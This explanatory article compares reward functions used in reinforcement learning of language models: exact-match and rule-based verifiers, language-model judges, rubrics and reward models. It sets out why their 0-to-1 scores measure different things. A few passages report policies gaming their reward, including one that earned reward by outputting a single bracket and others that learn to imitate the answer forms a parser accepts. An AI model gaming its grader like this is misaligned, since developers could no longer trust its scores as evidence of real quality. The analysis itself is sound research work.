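# Why reward scores from a model judge and from exact match cannot be compared directly

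## What is a reward function, and what does its score report?

A reward score is the number a reward function computes for an answer. Two reward functions can both return numbers from 0 to 1 but measure different things, so an answer that scores 0.8 on one may be better or worse than an answer that scores 0.9 on the other.

A reward function is a procedure that takes a question, an answer and often a reference answer (the answer stored with the question, which the developer takes to be correct) and returns a number. Developers use reward functions in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model, called the policy in the literature, produces answers and is updated according to their scores. Developers want better answers, but they cannot put "better" into a program directly, so they write or train something that approximates it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues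 (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguish a true reward, which nobody has access to, from the proxy reward that training maximises. The true reward is close to what people ordinarily mean by the "quality" of an answer. Proxies include written rules, trained reward models and language-model judges.

### The training loop

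OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers who train the company's models on their own tasks, summarizes the training loop as sample, grade, update. The policy produces several answers to a question, and the reward function scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The loop repeats with the next questions until the data run out or someone stops the job.

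*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems. Each step scored eight answers to each of 32 questions, giving 256 scores per step and 25,600 over a 100-step run. They repeated the run several times, changing only the reward function. One function checked answers against the answer key, and another assigned 1 or 0 by coin flip.

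The training loop can use a coin flip as its reward function because it only needs a number for each answer. The difference between the coin flip and an answer key shows only when someone tests the trained models against reference answers. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, training on the answer key raised accuracy from 72.2% to 76.9%, while training on the coin flip added 0.65 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The mean reward of the coin-flip run must stay near 0.5 throughout training, whatever the answers look like, so that score carries no information about them.

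### Where people read the mean reward

Each score applies to one answer, but people usually look at the mean reward, which is the average over many answers. They first see it as a curve plotted during training. OpenAI's service publishes two such averages. The training mean covers the answers sampled in the current step, and the validation mean covers answers to a separate, fixed set of questions.

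In the guide's record of a real job, the training mean was 0.42 and the validation mean was 0.68 at step 10 of 20, and the same grader scored both. The token counts in that record imply only 20 validation answers, so chance may explain part of the gap, but different questions can produce such a gap by themselves. For this reason, OpenAI warns that training means from different steps are not directly comparable. A mean reward therefore depends on the questions as well as the policy, even when the reward function stays the same.

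People also use these averages to choose models and often to report results. The service saves a copy of the model at each validation step and keeps the three with the highest validation mean, so it uses the reward score to choose a model as well as to train it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 for a policy that learned from a larger judge. These figures are averages on particular criteria, as a particular judge applied them.

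It is easy to mistake a training signal for a test score. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) points out that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, since both score how good generated text is. Developers use reward models to improve a model and metrics to monitor it. Gehrmann wants the two research fields to learn from each other, but he also argues that a reward model built around one organisation's application and policies (what the model should refuse, for example) is "inherently not comparable to another".

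### The main kinds of reward function

Exact match is the simplest kind of reward function. It returns 1 if the extracted answer equals the reference answer under fixed rules and 0 otherwise. For "What is 7 × 8?", the answer "56" gets 1 and "54" gets 0. A rule-based verifier is a program that uses written rules to decide whether an answer is equivalent to the reference, so it can accept "1/2" when the reference is "0.5". Exact match is the special case in which the rules accept only matching text.

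Even a rule-based reward may measure more than correctness. According to Ackermann and colleagues, these rewards often include a second term for format, because the program has to find the final answer before it can check it. The two terms are added together, so a wrong answer in the required format can still receive some reward.

A judge is a language model that scores another model's answers, usually because someone has prompted it to. A developer might ask it, say, how well an explanation agrees with a company's security policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Where one overall verdict seems too coarse, the developer can give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria to check one by one ("names the drug's main side effect", "advises seeing a doctor"). Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as

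$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where x is the question, y the answer, s the score on criterion c_k, and w_k the weight of that criterion.

The weighted sum is one of several ways to turn a judge's verdicts into a score. *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trains models to follow complicated instructions, also uses a rubric, but gives 1 only if the answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. If a rubric has five equally weighted criteria and an answer meets four, the weighted sum returns 0.8 while the all-or-nothing rule returns 0 from the same verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that even with the rubric and the arithmetic fixed, the choice of judge changed the policy that came out of training. "We used a rubric reward" is therefore an incomplete description, because the reward function consists of the rubric, the judge that applies it and the rule that turns verdicts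 into a number.

A reward model works differently. Its developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, ask people (or another model) which answer they prefer, and train a model to give the preferred answer the higher number. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring answer a₁ to answer a₀ is

$$P(a_1 > a_0) = \sigma\big(R(a_1) - R(a_0)\big),$$

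where R is the reward and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two rewards enters. Add 10 to the score of every answer to some question and every predicted preference stays as it was, so the training data cannot pin down where zero lies. A reward model might give one answer 3.1 and another −0.4 (invented values), and this would say which it ranks higher and by how much, but 3.1 has no meaning by itself. Agnihotri and Kapoor accordingly describe such scores as meaningful only within one question.

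Developers also combine these kinds of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a developer who can check correctness must still decide what to reward and by how much, because they may also care about style, consistency or length. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a mixed reward to train a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's action. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the developers multiply the average by 5, giving a score between 5 and 25. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and returns 0 or 1, which the developers rescale to 0 or 25. They then combine the judge's and program's scores in a ratio of 9 to 1.

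Suppose, with invented ratings, that the judge's average is 4, which makes its part of the reward 20 before weighting. If the ratio stands for weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a prediction that passes the program's check receives 20.5 and one that fails receives 18. Failing the only objective test in the reward therefore lowers it by 2.5 points out of 25. The developers may have good reasons for that weighting, but a reader couldn't infer it from a total of 18.

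### One range for every grader

These differences are hard to see because the reward functions all use the same 0-to-1 range. OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to the reward functions that customers could choose from, describes every grader as returning a grade from 0 to 1. Its "score model" is what researchers call a judge.

| Grader | What it computes | What 0.8 on one answer would report |
|---|---|---|
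| String check | Whether the answer equals, or contains, the reference text | Nothing; one answer gets 0 or 1, and 0.8 can arise only as a mean |
| Text similarity | Closeness of answer and reference on one of eleven measures | A degree of similarity on the chosen measure |
| Score model | A number that another language model produces from a prompt | That the other model produced 0.8 |
| Python code | Whatever the customer's function returns | Whatever the customer programmed |
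| Combination | A formula over the grades above | A mixture that many different part-scores could produce |

Small settings can change the score within each row. The answer "paris" gets 0 against the reference "Paris" under one string-check operation, and 1 under another that ignores capitals. Under the guide's sample prompt for a score model, an answer gets 1 if it matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if the two are "somewhat similar in meaning", and 0 otherwise. Another customer could write a prompt in which 0.5 means a much better or much worse answer. In the sample Python grader, a text-matching library returns a number out of 100, which the code divides by 100 to give a score between 0 and 1.

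Combinations are the hardest to read back. OpenAI's security example asks the policy for a verdict on whether a company complies with some requirement, together with an explanation. A string check scores the verdict, a judge scores the explanation, and each counts for half. A total of 0.5 may mean a correct verdict with a worthless explanation, or a wrong verdict with a flawless one. (The service does publish the mean for each grader separately, so a customer who looks can tell these apart on average.)

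A score of 0 is also ambiguous. An answer gets 0 if a customer's Python function crashes or if the judge returns something that is not a number, so a low mean reward can come from bad answers or from a faulty grader. *Qwen-AgentWorld* also defaults to 0 when the judge fails to produce a valid score. The lowest rating its judge can give is 5, so the policy gets a lower reward when the judge fails than when it gives the worst rating.

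According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on June 3, 2026 that it would shut down its evaluation platform, including these graders, on November 30, 2026. Customers still actively using fine-tuning will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Fireworks AI followed the same scoring convention in its managed version of this kind of training, which is also deprecated. It asked customers for an evaluator that scores from 0 to 1, which they could build from rules, tests, a judge or a hybrid.

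A common range lets a customer swap one grader for another, or average two of them, without rewriting the rest of the job. But the range is a convention of the interface, and sharing it doesn't make two scores comparable, just as attendance of 80% and humidity of 80% are on the same scale but measure different things.

Other developers use other ranges. *FairJudge* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a judge, gives a reward of 2 for a correct verdict on a pair of answers and 0 for a wrong one. *OG-Rank* (2025) takes the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets, from 0 to 1, and rescales it linearly to a range of −3 to 3. A share of 0.8 becomes 1.8, with no information added or lost.

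*M★: Every Task Deserves Its Own Memory Harness* (2026) tests agents on two benchmarks that are scored differently. On ALFWorld, a text game, an agent scores 1 if it completes the task within 50 steps and 0 if it does not. HealthBench is a set of health conversations, each with a rubric that gives points for good traits and deducts them for bad ones. The score is the sum of the points for all criteria that apply, divided by the total positive points available. Negative scores are raised to 0, so an answer that totals −6 points scores the same as one that totals 0. Suppose a rubric offers 5, 3 and 2 points for good traits and deducts 4 for a dangerous omission. An answer with the first two good traits and the omission scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4. A mean of 0.4 on ALFWorld means that the agent finished 40% of its tasks, but 0.4 on HealthBench means that the answer's net points were 40% of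 the positive points available.

A developer can give a score of 0.8 a consistent meaning across questions, but this takes work outside the reward function. Agnihotri and Kapoor want a reward of 0.8 to mean that about 80% of the answers with that score are correct. They collected 1,024 answers whose correctness they already knew and used them to fit a correction to their judge's raw output. That output already ranged from 0 to 1, but its link to correctness came from the labeled answers.

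## What does an exact-match score measure?

An exact-match score is the share of answers that a program marked as matching the reference answer. It is usually lower than the share of correct answers, because programs reject some correct answers in forms their rules don't cover. How many they reject depends on the program, the questions and the policy, so an exact-match score of 0.9 doesn't correspond to a fixed share of correct answers either.

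### From an answer to a score

Suppose a policy works through a word problem and ends with "so the total is 42 dollars", while the reference answer is "42". A program turns this text into a score in five steps:

1. It extracts the final answer from the text ("42 dollars").
2. It normalises the answer, which means removing differences that shouldn't count, such as extra spaces, capitals or a currency ("42").
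3. It compares the result with the reference answer.
4. It returns 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.
5. It does the same for every other answer and averages the results.

The way an answer is extracted from the text can by itself determine the exact-match score. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of failed and repaired training runs, Verma (2026) warns against the shortcut of taking the last number in the text. If the correct answer is 6 and the policy adds "which is 6 dollars for each of the 7 friends", the last number is 7, and the correct answer gets 0.

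Developers therefore usually tell the policy where to put its final answer. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asks for it on the last line and scores only that line. In mathematics, the answer usually goes in a box, which the policy writes with a command in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. Verma's extractor returns nothing unless it finds exactly one box, so a response with no box or more than one fails even if the number is right. Verma accepts this because a program that guesses at the answer may reward text that only looks like one.

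In one of Verma's evaluations, a model used its entire 512-token limit on reasoning before writing its boxed answer. The extractor took a number from the middle of the working instead, which made the model look broken. Verma raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, switched off the model's long reasoning mode and accepted only boxed answers. The same model then scored 90.5%, and the model it had started from scored 89.5%. With only 200 questions, the one-point gap could easily be due to chance.

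### Different rules for the same comparison

Exact-match programs use different rules for which answers count as equivalent to the reference. The table below compares five invented answers with the reference "3 hours" under three plausible rules.

| Answer | Identical text | Number within 10%, units ignored | Equal after converting units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.0 hours | 0 | 1 | 1 |
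| 180 minutes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.8 hours | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 minutes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **0.2** | **0.8** | **0.6** |

If the question has an exact answer, three of the five answers are correct, and only the last rule gives a score of three out of five. Comparing the text misses two correct answers. Comparing the numbers misses "180 minutes" but accepts two wrong answers, so it gives the highest of the three scores. Su and colleagues describe conventional rule-based rewards in general as exact match on the final answer, so a reader can't tell from the name "exact match" which rule produced a score.

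More elaborate verifiers parse both answers as mathematical expressions and check whether they are algebraically equal. But some equivalences depend on the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for an angle, where the reference is π/4 and the rule-based verifier rejects the policy's answer of 45°, the same angle in degrees. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that the question is an optional input to a verifier. A program that doesn't receive the question can't use it to settle such cases.

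Some developers replace the choice between 0 and 1 with several levels. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on grade-school word problems with a reward that pays:

- +3.0 for an exact match
- +1.5 for a match after removing stray whitespace
- +0.9 for a number within 10% of the reference
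- +0.5 for a number within 20%
- −1.5 for any other wrong answer
- −2.5 for a missing or unreadable answer

Partial credit for close answers can reverse the ranking of two policies. A policy that is always 8% off gets a mean of 0.9, while one that is exactly right on half the questions and far off on the rest gets (3.0 − 1.5) / 2 = 0.75. Under plain exact match, they would get 0 and 0.5. Ahmadi and colleagues also add two format rewards worth up to 5 points together, so a wrong answer in perfect format totals 3.5 out of a possible 8.

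### Precision, recall and the highest possible score

A verifier can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall for three widely used rule-based verifiers.

They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected two answers to each question, for a total of 8,000 examples. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled whether each answer matched the reference. To check these labels, two people judged 1,000 examples, 200 from each mathematics dataset and 200 from a general science dataset. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

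The table gives the recall of each verifier on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open reasoning model.

| Verifier | Method | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | Mainly text matching | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | Parses LaTeX | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | Parses LaTeX | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

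Precision was about 99% or higher on all four mathematics datasets, so an answer that passed was almost certainly a match. Recall was much lower. Huang and colleagues report an average of 86%, which matches the VERL verifier's average across the four datasets. The two verifiers that parse LaTeX average 92% and 93%.

The verifier's recall sets the highest score a policy can reach. If a policy answered every Skywork-OR1 question correctly and the VERL verifier accepted 78% of the answers, the exact-match score would be 0.78. On general science, a policy that got every question right could score 0.47 with the Hugging Face verifier.

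This ceiling depends on the policy as well as the verifier. Huang and colleagues measured recall on one model's answers, and a policy that writes its answers more plainly would lose fewer points. Training can teach a policy to do this, which can raise its score even if it gets no more answers right. Verma similarly argues that rejecting correct answers for their form teaches the policy to imitate the forms the parser accepts.

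The ceiling also tends to be lower for better models. For the Hugging Face verifier, recall averaged 0.92 on answers from two reasoning models and was higher on answers from two weaker ones. Huang and colleagues explain that only the stronger models solve the harder questions, whose answers the rules handle badly. The verifier therefore rejects a larger share of a stronger model's correct answers, so the scores understate its lead.

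One remedy is to have a language model recheck every answer that the rules reject. On Skywork-OR1, the Hugging Face verifier alone had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.88. Adding general-verifier, a small model trained to compare answers with a reference, raised recall to 0.98 and lowered precision only to 0.98. Adding an ordinary model of similar size, Qwen2.5-1.5B, raised recall to 0.92 but lowered precision to 0.95. Those extra wrong acceptances can matter a great deal in training. One of Huang and colleagues' policies learned to earn reward by outputting a single bracket.

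### Why verifiers reject correct answers

Xu and colleagues looked for the causes in a larger set of answers. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer, four times each, the more than 250,000 mathematics problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified. They kept the 226,000 boxed answers that a rule-based program called Prime Verifier had marked wrong. Two language models rechecked these answers, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers read 200 of those 87,000 and disagreed with the models on one.

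The abstract of *TinyV* gives this figure as a share of all the model's responses, but it is a share of only the rejected ones. It can be high even when recall is good. Suppose a verifier accepts 80 of 100 answers, all of them correct, and 8 of the 20 it rejects are also correct. Then 40% of its rejections are mistakes, but its recall is 80/88, or about 0.91.

The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. Formatting differences, such as a missing space, were second. Differences in notation were third, such as when one used an interval and the other an inequality. Xu and colleagues sorted the causes into seven classes with 31 subclasses. With so many causes, it is hard for developers to fix the problem by adding rules one at a time.

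They instead trained a small language model, also called TinyV, to recheck Prime Verifier's rejections during training. They compared two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained with TinyV and one without. On 250 questions chosen because their answers are hard to verify, a language model marked the answers, and the copy trained with TinyV scored 68.7% and the other 58.6%. On three standard benchmarks that Prime Verifier marked, the two copies averaged 49.7% and 49.5%. The gap may be smaller there because the standard benchmarks have easier answers to verify, or because Prime Verifier rejected the very answers on which the copies differed, and these results can't show which.

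Rules have the most trouble when the answer is a formula. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) studies questions whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. In one example, the reference was −4ni and the policy answered −4in. The order of the factors doesn't affect the product, but the rule-based check did not treat the two as equal. In another, the formulas differed only in the name of a counting variable (n or m), the way its range was written, and a few introductory words.

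Aggarwal and colleagues compared math-verify with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to find out whether rules or a model judged such cases better. Math-verify is the library behind the Hugging Face verifier, and Verma recommends it. They sampled 200 cases in which the two disagreed, 100 in each direction, and had two people judge each case. The two people agreed on 168 cases and sided with o3 in 94% of those.

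The sample contains only disagreements, so the 6% doesn't measure math-verify's general accuracy. The sample does show that rules can accept wrong answers as well as reject correct ones. The published precision and recall imply that math-verify accepted 93 of the 168 answers, and only 5 of those 93 were equivalent to the reference. So the near-perfect precision that Huang and colleagues found may not carry over to more complicated answers.

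Aggarwal and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with three different verifiers. They used two sets of questions: DeepScaleR, which has mostly short numerical answers, and their own Principia Collection, in which every answer is a mathematical object. Before training, the model averaged 13.3% across the test benchmarks.

| Verifier used in training | Agreement with people on the 168 cases | Average after training on DeepScaleR | Average after training on the Principia Collection |
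|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 6% | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| general-verifier (small trained model) | 83% | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (large general model) | 95% | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The choice of verifier made little difference for numerical answers, but it determined whether training worked for mathematical objects. Model-based verifiers aren't always better, though. Training with general-verifier left the policy worse than before, even though general-verifier had agreed with people in 83% of the difficult cases. That agreement rate was therefore a poor guide to how well it would work as a reward. GPT-OSS-120B also had an advantage because it wrote the reference answers in the Principia Collection and may recognise its own conventions more easily.

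The same problem appears outside mathematics. Su and colleagues turned multiple-choice exam questions from medicine, law, economics and other subjects into questions with free-form answers. With one training algorithm, a policy trained on exact match scored 24.2% on the final test, and a policy trained on a language model's verdicts scored 26.6%. Both rewards were either 0 or 1, and only the method of comparing answers changed. The gap may overstate the benefit of the language model's verdicts, since the same model also marked the final test.

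### What the score leaves out

Even a verifier with perfect precision and recall would compare only the final answer. A policy gets 1 if it makes two errors that cancel out, and 0 if it reasons correctly but miscopies the last digit. Ahmadi and colleagues note that a reward for the final answer can't reliably distinguish faithful reasoning from shallow pattern matching. The score also doesn't depend on the explanation, so a clear derivation that a student could learn from gets the same 1 as a bare number.

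Exact match gives lucky guesses full credit. A policy that picks at random among ten options is right one time in ten, so a mean score of 0.1 requires no knowledge. Options can also help a policy that isn't guessing. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a model that found the right choice by working backwards from the listed options, but made false assumptions and failed when they removed the options. Across the models they tested, removing the options lowered performance by 10–20%. They expected some drop, because producing a formula is harder than choosing one, but the size of the drop suggests that the models relied heavily on the options.

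Finally, the reference answer may be wrong. In that case, a correct answer gets 0, and an answer that repeats the mistake gets 1. Xu and colleagues found three such questions while using two models to recheck rejected answers, though they didn't search for them systematically.

Published precision figures don't account for incorrect reference answers. Huang and colleagues told both GPT-4o and the human annotators to decide whether an answer was equivalent to the reference, without solving the problem. A precision of 99% therefore means 99% of accepted answers matched the reference, whether or not the reference was correct.

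The risk is greater when a model writes the references. For each question in the Principia Collection, GPT-OSS-120B produced eight answers, and the most common one became the reference if at least five agreed. If five of the eight give the same wrong answer, that answer becomes the reference, and a response that matches it scores 1.

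## What does a judge's score measure?

A judge's score is one language model's assessment of another model's answer, expressed as a number. An average score of 0.8 can mean that the judge accepted 80% of the answers, rated them 4 out of 5 on average, gave the word "yes" an average probability of 0.8, or found that they met 80% of a rubric by weight. The same answers can also score higher or lower depending on which model judges them, what its prompt says, whether it is given a reference answer, and chance.

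### Why developers use judges

Rules can check only some of the answers that developers want to reward. Su and colleagues found that 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data had a single numerical answer that rules could verify, as did 45.4% of the problems in other subjects. The reference answers in their mathematics tests average 34 to 54 words, depending on school level, compared with about one word in the standard test sets GSM8K and MATH. A program that compares text can rarely match a correct answer to a 50-word reference, but a judge can recognise a paraphrase.

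Judges also tend to agree with each other when they have a reference. Su and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o judge whether answers matched their references, and Cohen's kappa between the two models was above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for the other subjects. Two judges can agree and both be wrong, but on the disputed formulas that Aggarwal and colleagues sampled, people nearly always agreed with the judge rather than the rules.

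A judge can also score a quality that has no reference or formula. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tried this with LunarLander, a simulation in which a small neural network learns to land a spacecraft. Yu also required the spacecraft to finish on the left half of the pad, which the simulation's own reward ignores. Yu gave a judge this requirement in plain language and had it rank text descriptions of the attempts. In all five training runs, at least 97% of the attempts that didn't crash ended on the left, compared with 52% under the simulation's reward.

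A network trained on the judge's rankings landed in 27% of attempts, compared with 92% when the rankings came from the true objective. Yu links the gap to early training, when almost every attempt crashes and the judge can't distinguish a slightly better crash from a slightly worse one.

### Four forms of score

The simplest judge answers yes or no. Su and colleagues' prompt shows it the question, the last line of the answer and the reference. It must output YES if the two match, and NO if they don't or if the answer is unclear. Each answer gets 1 or 0, and the mean is

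$$\text{mean} = \frac{\text{number of answers the judge accepted}}{\text{number of answers}}.$$

A mean of 0.8 therefore means that the judge accepted 80% of the answers. The prompt determines what acceptance means. One of the prompts in *VerifyBench* (2025) gives the judge a mathematics problem and an answer but no reference, so the judge has to work out whether the answer is correct. With that prompt, 0.8 is the share of answers the judge marked correct, and the judge will be wrong about some problems it can't solve.

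A second kind of judge gives a rating, such as 1 to 5, which the developer rescales. To make the worst rating 0 and the best 1, the formula is

$$\text{score} = \frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}},$$

where v is the rating. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, use this for ratings from 1 to 5, which gives (v − 1)/4, and for scores from 0 to 100, which gives v/100. A developer might instead divide a 1-to-5 rating by 5, which looks similar but produces different numbers.

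| Rating | Divided by 5 | (v − 1)/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by 5 gives a policy an average score of at least 0.2, even if every answer gets the lowest rating, which is 1. A mean score of 0.8 means an average rating of 4 under the first rule and 4.2 under the second. On a 0-to-10 scale, where the developer divides by 10, it means an average rating of 8.

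Averaging ratings also treats every step on the scale as equal. Ten answers rated 4 have the same mean as five rated 5 and five rated 3, even if a 3 means the answer is unusable.

The third form uses the judge's probabilities. Before a language model outputs a word, it assigns a probability to every word it could output next. Su and colleagues read off the probability of the verdict and compute

$$r = \begin{cases} P(\text{yes}) & \text{if the verdict is yes,} \\ 1 - P(\text{no}) & \text{if the verdict is no,} \\ 0 & \text{if the judge outputs anything else.} \end{cases}$$

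If the judge divides all its probability between the two words, the first two lines both equal the probability of "yes". A single answer can score 0.8, which a yes/no verdict doesn't allow. But that score means that 80% of answers with that score are correct only if the developer corrects the probabilities against labeled answers, as Agnihotri and Kapoor did.

The probability and the verdict can give very different means. Suppose a judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for each of ten answers. The mean probability is 0.8, but if the judge always outputs the more likely word, it accepts all ten and the mean verdict is 1. Su and colleagues trained policies with each kind of reward. On mathematics, the results under one training algorithm were almost the same, 62.2% with probabilities and 62.5% with verdicts, probably because the judge was nearly certain each time. On the other subjects, probabilities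 did better under that algorithm (31.2% against 27.3%), but the two did equally well under another.

The fourth form is the weighted rubric score. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, divide the weighted sum by the total weight, which keeps the score between 0 and 1:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where s_k is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise. The weights w_k are 3 for a core need, 2 for a significant issue and 1 for polish.

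One of their examples is a request for the investment strategy and history of every company on NASDAQ, an American stock exchange. The rubric has nine criteria with a total weight of 19. An answer that lacks both reliable sources and recent information loses 4 points (2 + 2) and gets 15/19, or 0.79. An answer that leaves out the companies' history and doesn't explain its jargon also loses 4 points (3 + 1) and gets the same score. An answer that fails all three core needs (listing the companies, describing their strategies and analysing their history) can still get 10/19, or 0.53, if it is well organised, well sourced and precise. With equal weights, it would get 6/9, or 0.67.

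### What makes a judge lenient or severe

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) considers a judge that checks answers against ten criteria. It defines the judge's leniency as the number of criteria the judge marks as met minus the number the answer actually meets, averaged over many answers. Leniency rises when the judge marks an unmet criterion as met and falls when it marks a met criterion as unmet.

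A judge's errors can make it lenient with weak answers and harsh with strong ones. Suppose a judge scores answers on ten criteria and, to use invented rates, marks 30% of unmet criteria as met and 5% of met criteria as unmet. An answer that meets four criteria scores 4 × 0.95 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.6 on average, which is 1.6 too high. An answer that meets nine scores 9 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.3 = 8.85, which is slightly too low. The two scores differ by 3.25, although the answers differ by five criteria. A reader therefore can't correct for the judge's leniency by subtracting the same amount from every score.

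A judge's score depends partly on which model is judging. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 model judges score the same 977 Portuguese practice essays for a Brazilian school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 219 points more than the most severe, yet all 12 correlated about equally well with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation measures whether a judge gives higher scores to the essays that people score higher, so it doesn't change if the judge adds 200 points to every essay. A developer who picks a judge for its correlation with people therefore still doesn't know how severe it is.

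People also differ in severity, but trained people differ much less than model judges do. On a set of English essays scored by two trained people, the two differed by about 1% of the score range, while the judges differed by 15–33%. Part of this gap is due to the number of scorers, since the extremes of 11 judges would be expected to lie further apart than two people. After allowing for this, Sunkavalli still found that severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among judges as among trained people.

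Judges from the same model family can score at different levels. Sunkavalli tested five changes of model version, such as Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, and all five shifted the scores, one by 133 points out of 1,000. A provider also withdrew one of the judges partway through the study. If a developer's judge changes during a project, a jump in the mean reward may be due entirely to the new judge rather than the policy.

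A judge's score depends partly on its prompt. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had a judge mark the same answers to competition mathematics problems under a strict and a lenient instruction, without reference answers. On the 300 complete and readable answers, the judge's score exceeded the true accuracy by 0.143 under the strict instruction and by 0.290 under the lenient one. With gaps of that size, a policy that answered half the problems correctly would score about 0.64 or 0.79. In a similar test on programming problems, changing one word of the prompt caused some judges to go from rejecting too many solutions to accepting far too many.

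Less obvious changes, such as the format of the prompt, can also matter. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well judges grade AI agents' use of software tools, found that changing the format moved a judge's measured alignment by more than 5 percentage points for one pairing of judge and answering model. The size of the effect differed for other pairings, and on hard questions the direction sometimes differed too. So a developer can't correct for the prompt with a standard adjustment.

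Fu and colleagues had a language model write a second rubric for the NASDAQ question, this time from the viewpoints of five roles, including a user, a domain expert and an educator. The first rubric gives 3 points for listing every company, and an answer that goes through Apple, Amazon and other companies passes it. The second gives 3 points for admitting that this is impractical and 3 for offering a method instead, and an answer that declines to cover every company and proposes a narrower scope passes it.

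The choice also affects how well the scores identify good answers. Fu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B both to write rubrics and to apply them, and measured how often the answer labeled better in RewardBench-2, a standard test set, scored higher. Accuracy was 52.3% when the model wrote the rubric from the question alone, 64.4% when it also saw a sample answer, and 74.5% with the five roles.

A rubric doesn't guarantee that a judge will score each criterion independently. Sunkavalli's judges scored Brazilian essays on five competencies, and the five scores for each essay correlated more than differences in the essays could explain, which is called a halo effect. Scoring each competency in a separate request halved the effect. Trained people show halo effects too, and Sunkavalli found no good evidence that the judges' halo effect was larger.

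The choice of judge matters somewhat less when judges see a reference answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), 11 judges chose between answers to open-ended requests. Pairs of judges agreed 76.6% of the time on average without a reference and 81.4% with one.

A reference answer can help a judge, but it can also mislead one. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports results on 500 pairs in which the reference determines the only acceptable answer. Judges' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers, was 0.645 with no help and 0.919 with the reference. Part of this gain is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

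The result reversed when judges looked for errors in article summaries. A judge that saw only the article marked 31% of the correct sentences as errors, while one that also saw a reference summary marked 70%. An article has many good summaries, and the judge apparently treated departures from the reference as mistakes. For a task with many acceptable answers, adding a reference may therefore lower the scores of good answers that differ from it.

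A model judge can change its verdict when it scores the same answer again. Some of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely word and so repeat its verdict, but some verdicts still change. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped between repeated trials 13.3% of the time at temperature 1 and 2.8% at temperature 0. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rates were 13.9% and 7.9%. The variation at temperature 0 probably comes from how the provider's computers round numbers and process requests in batches.

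When a judge marks the same answer repeatedly, its scores can vary more if the answer is long. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a judge marked 60 physics essays six times at temperature 0, and no essay got the same total all six times. The standard deviation was about 3 marks out of 100, and the totals for a single essay differed by up to 15 marks.

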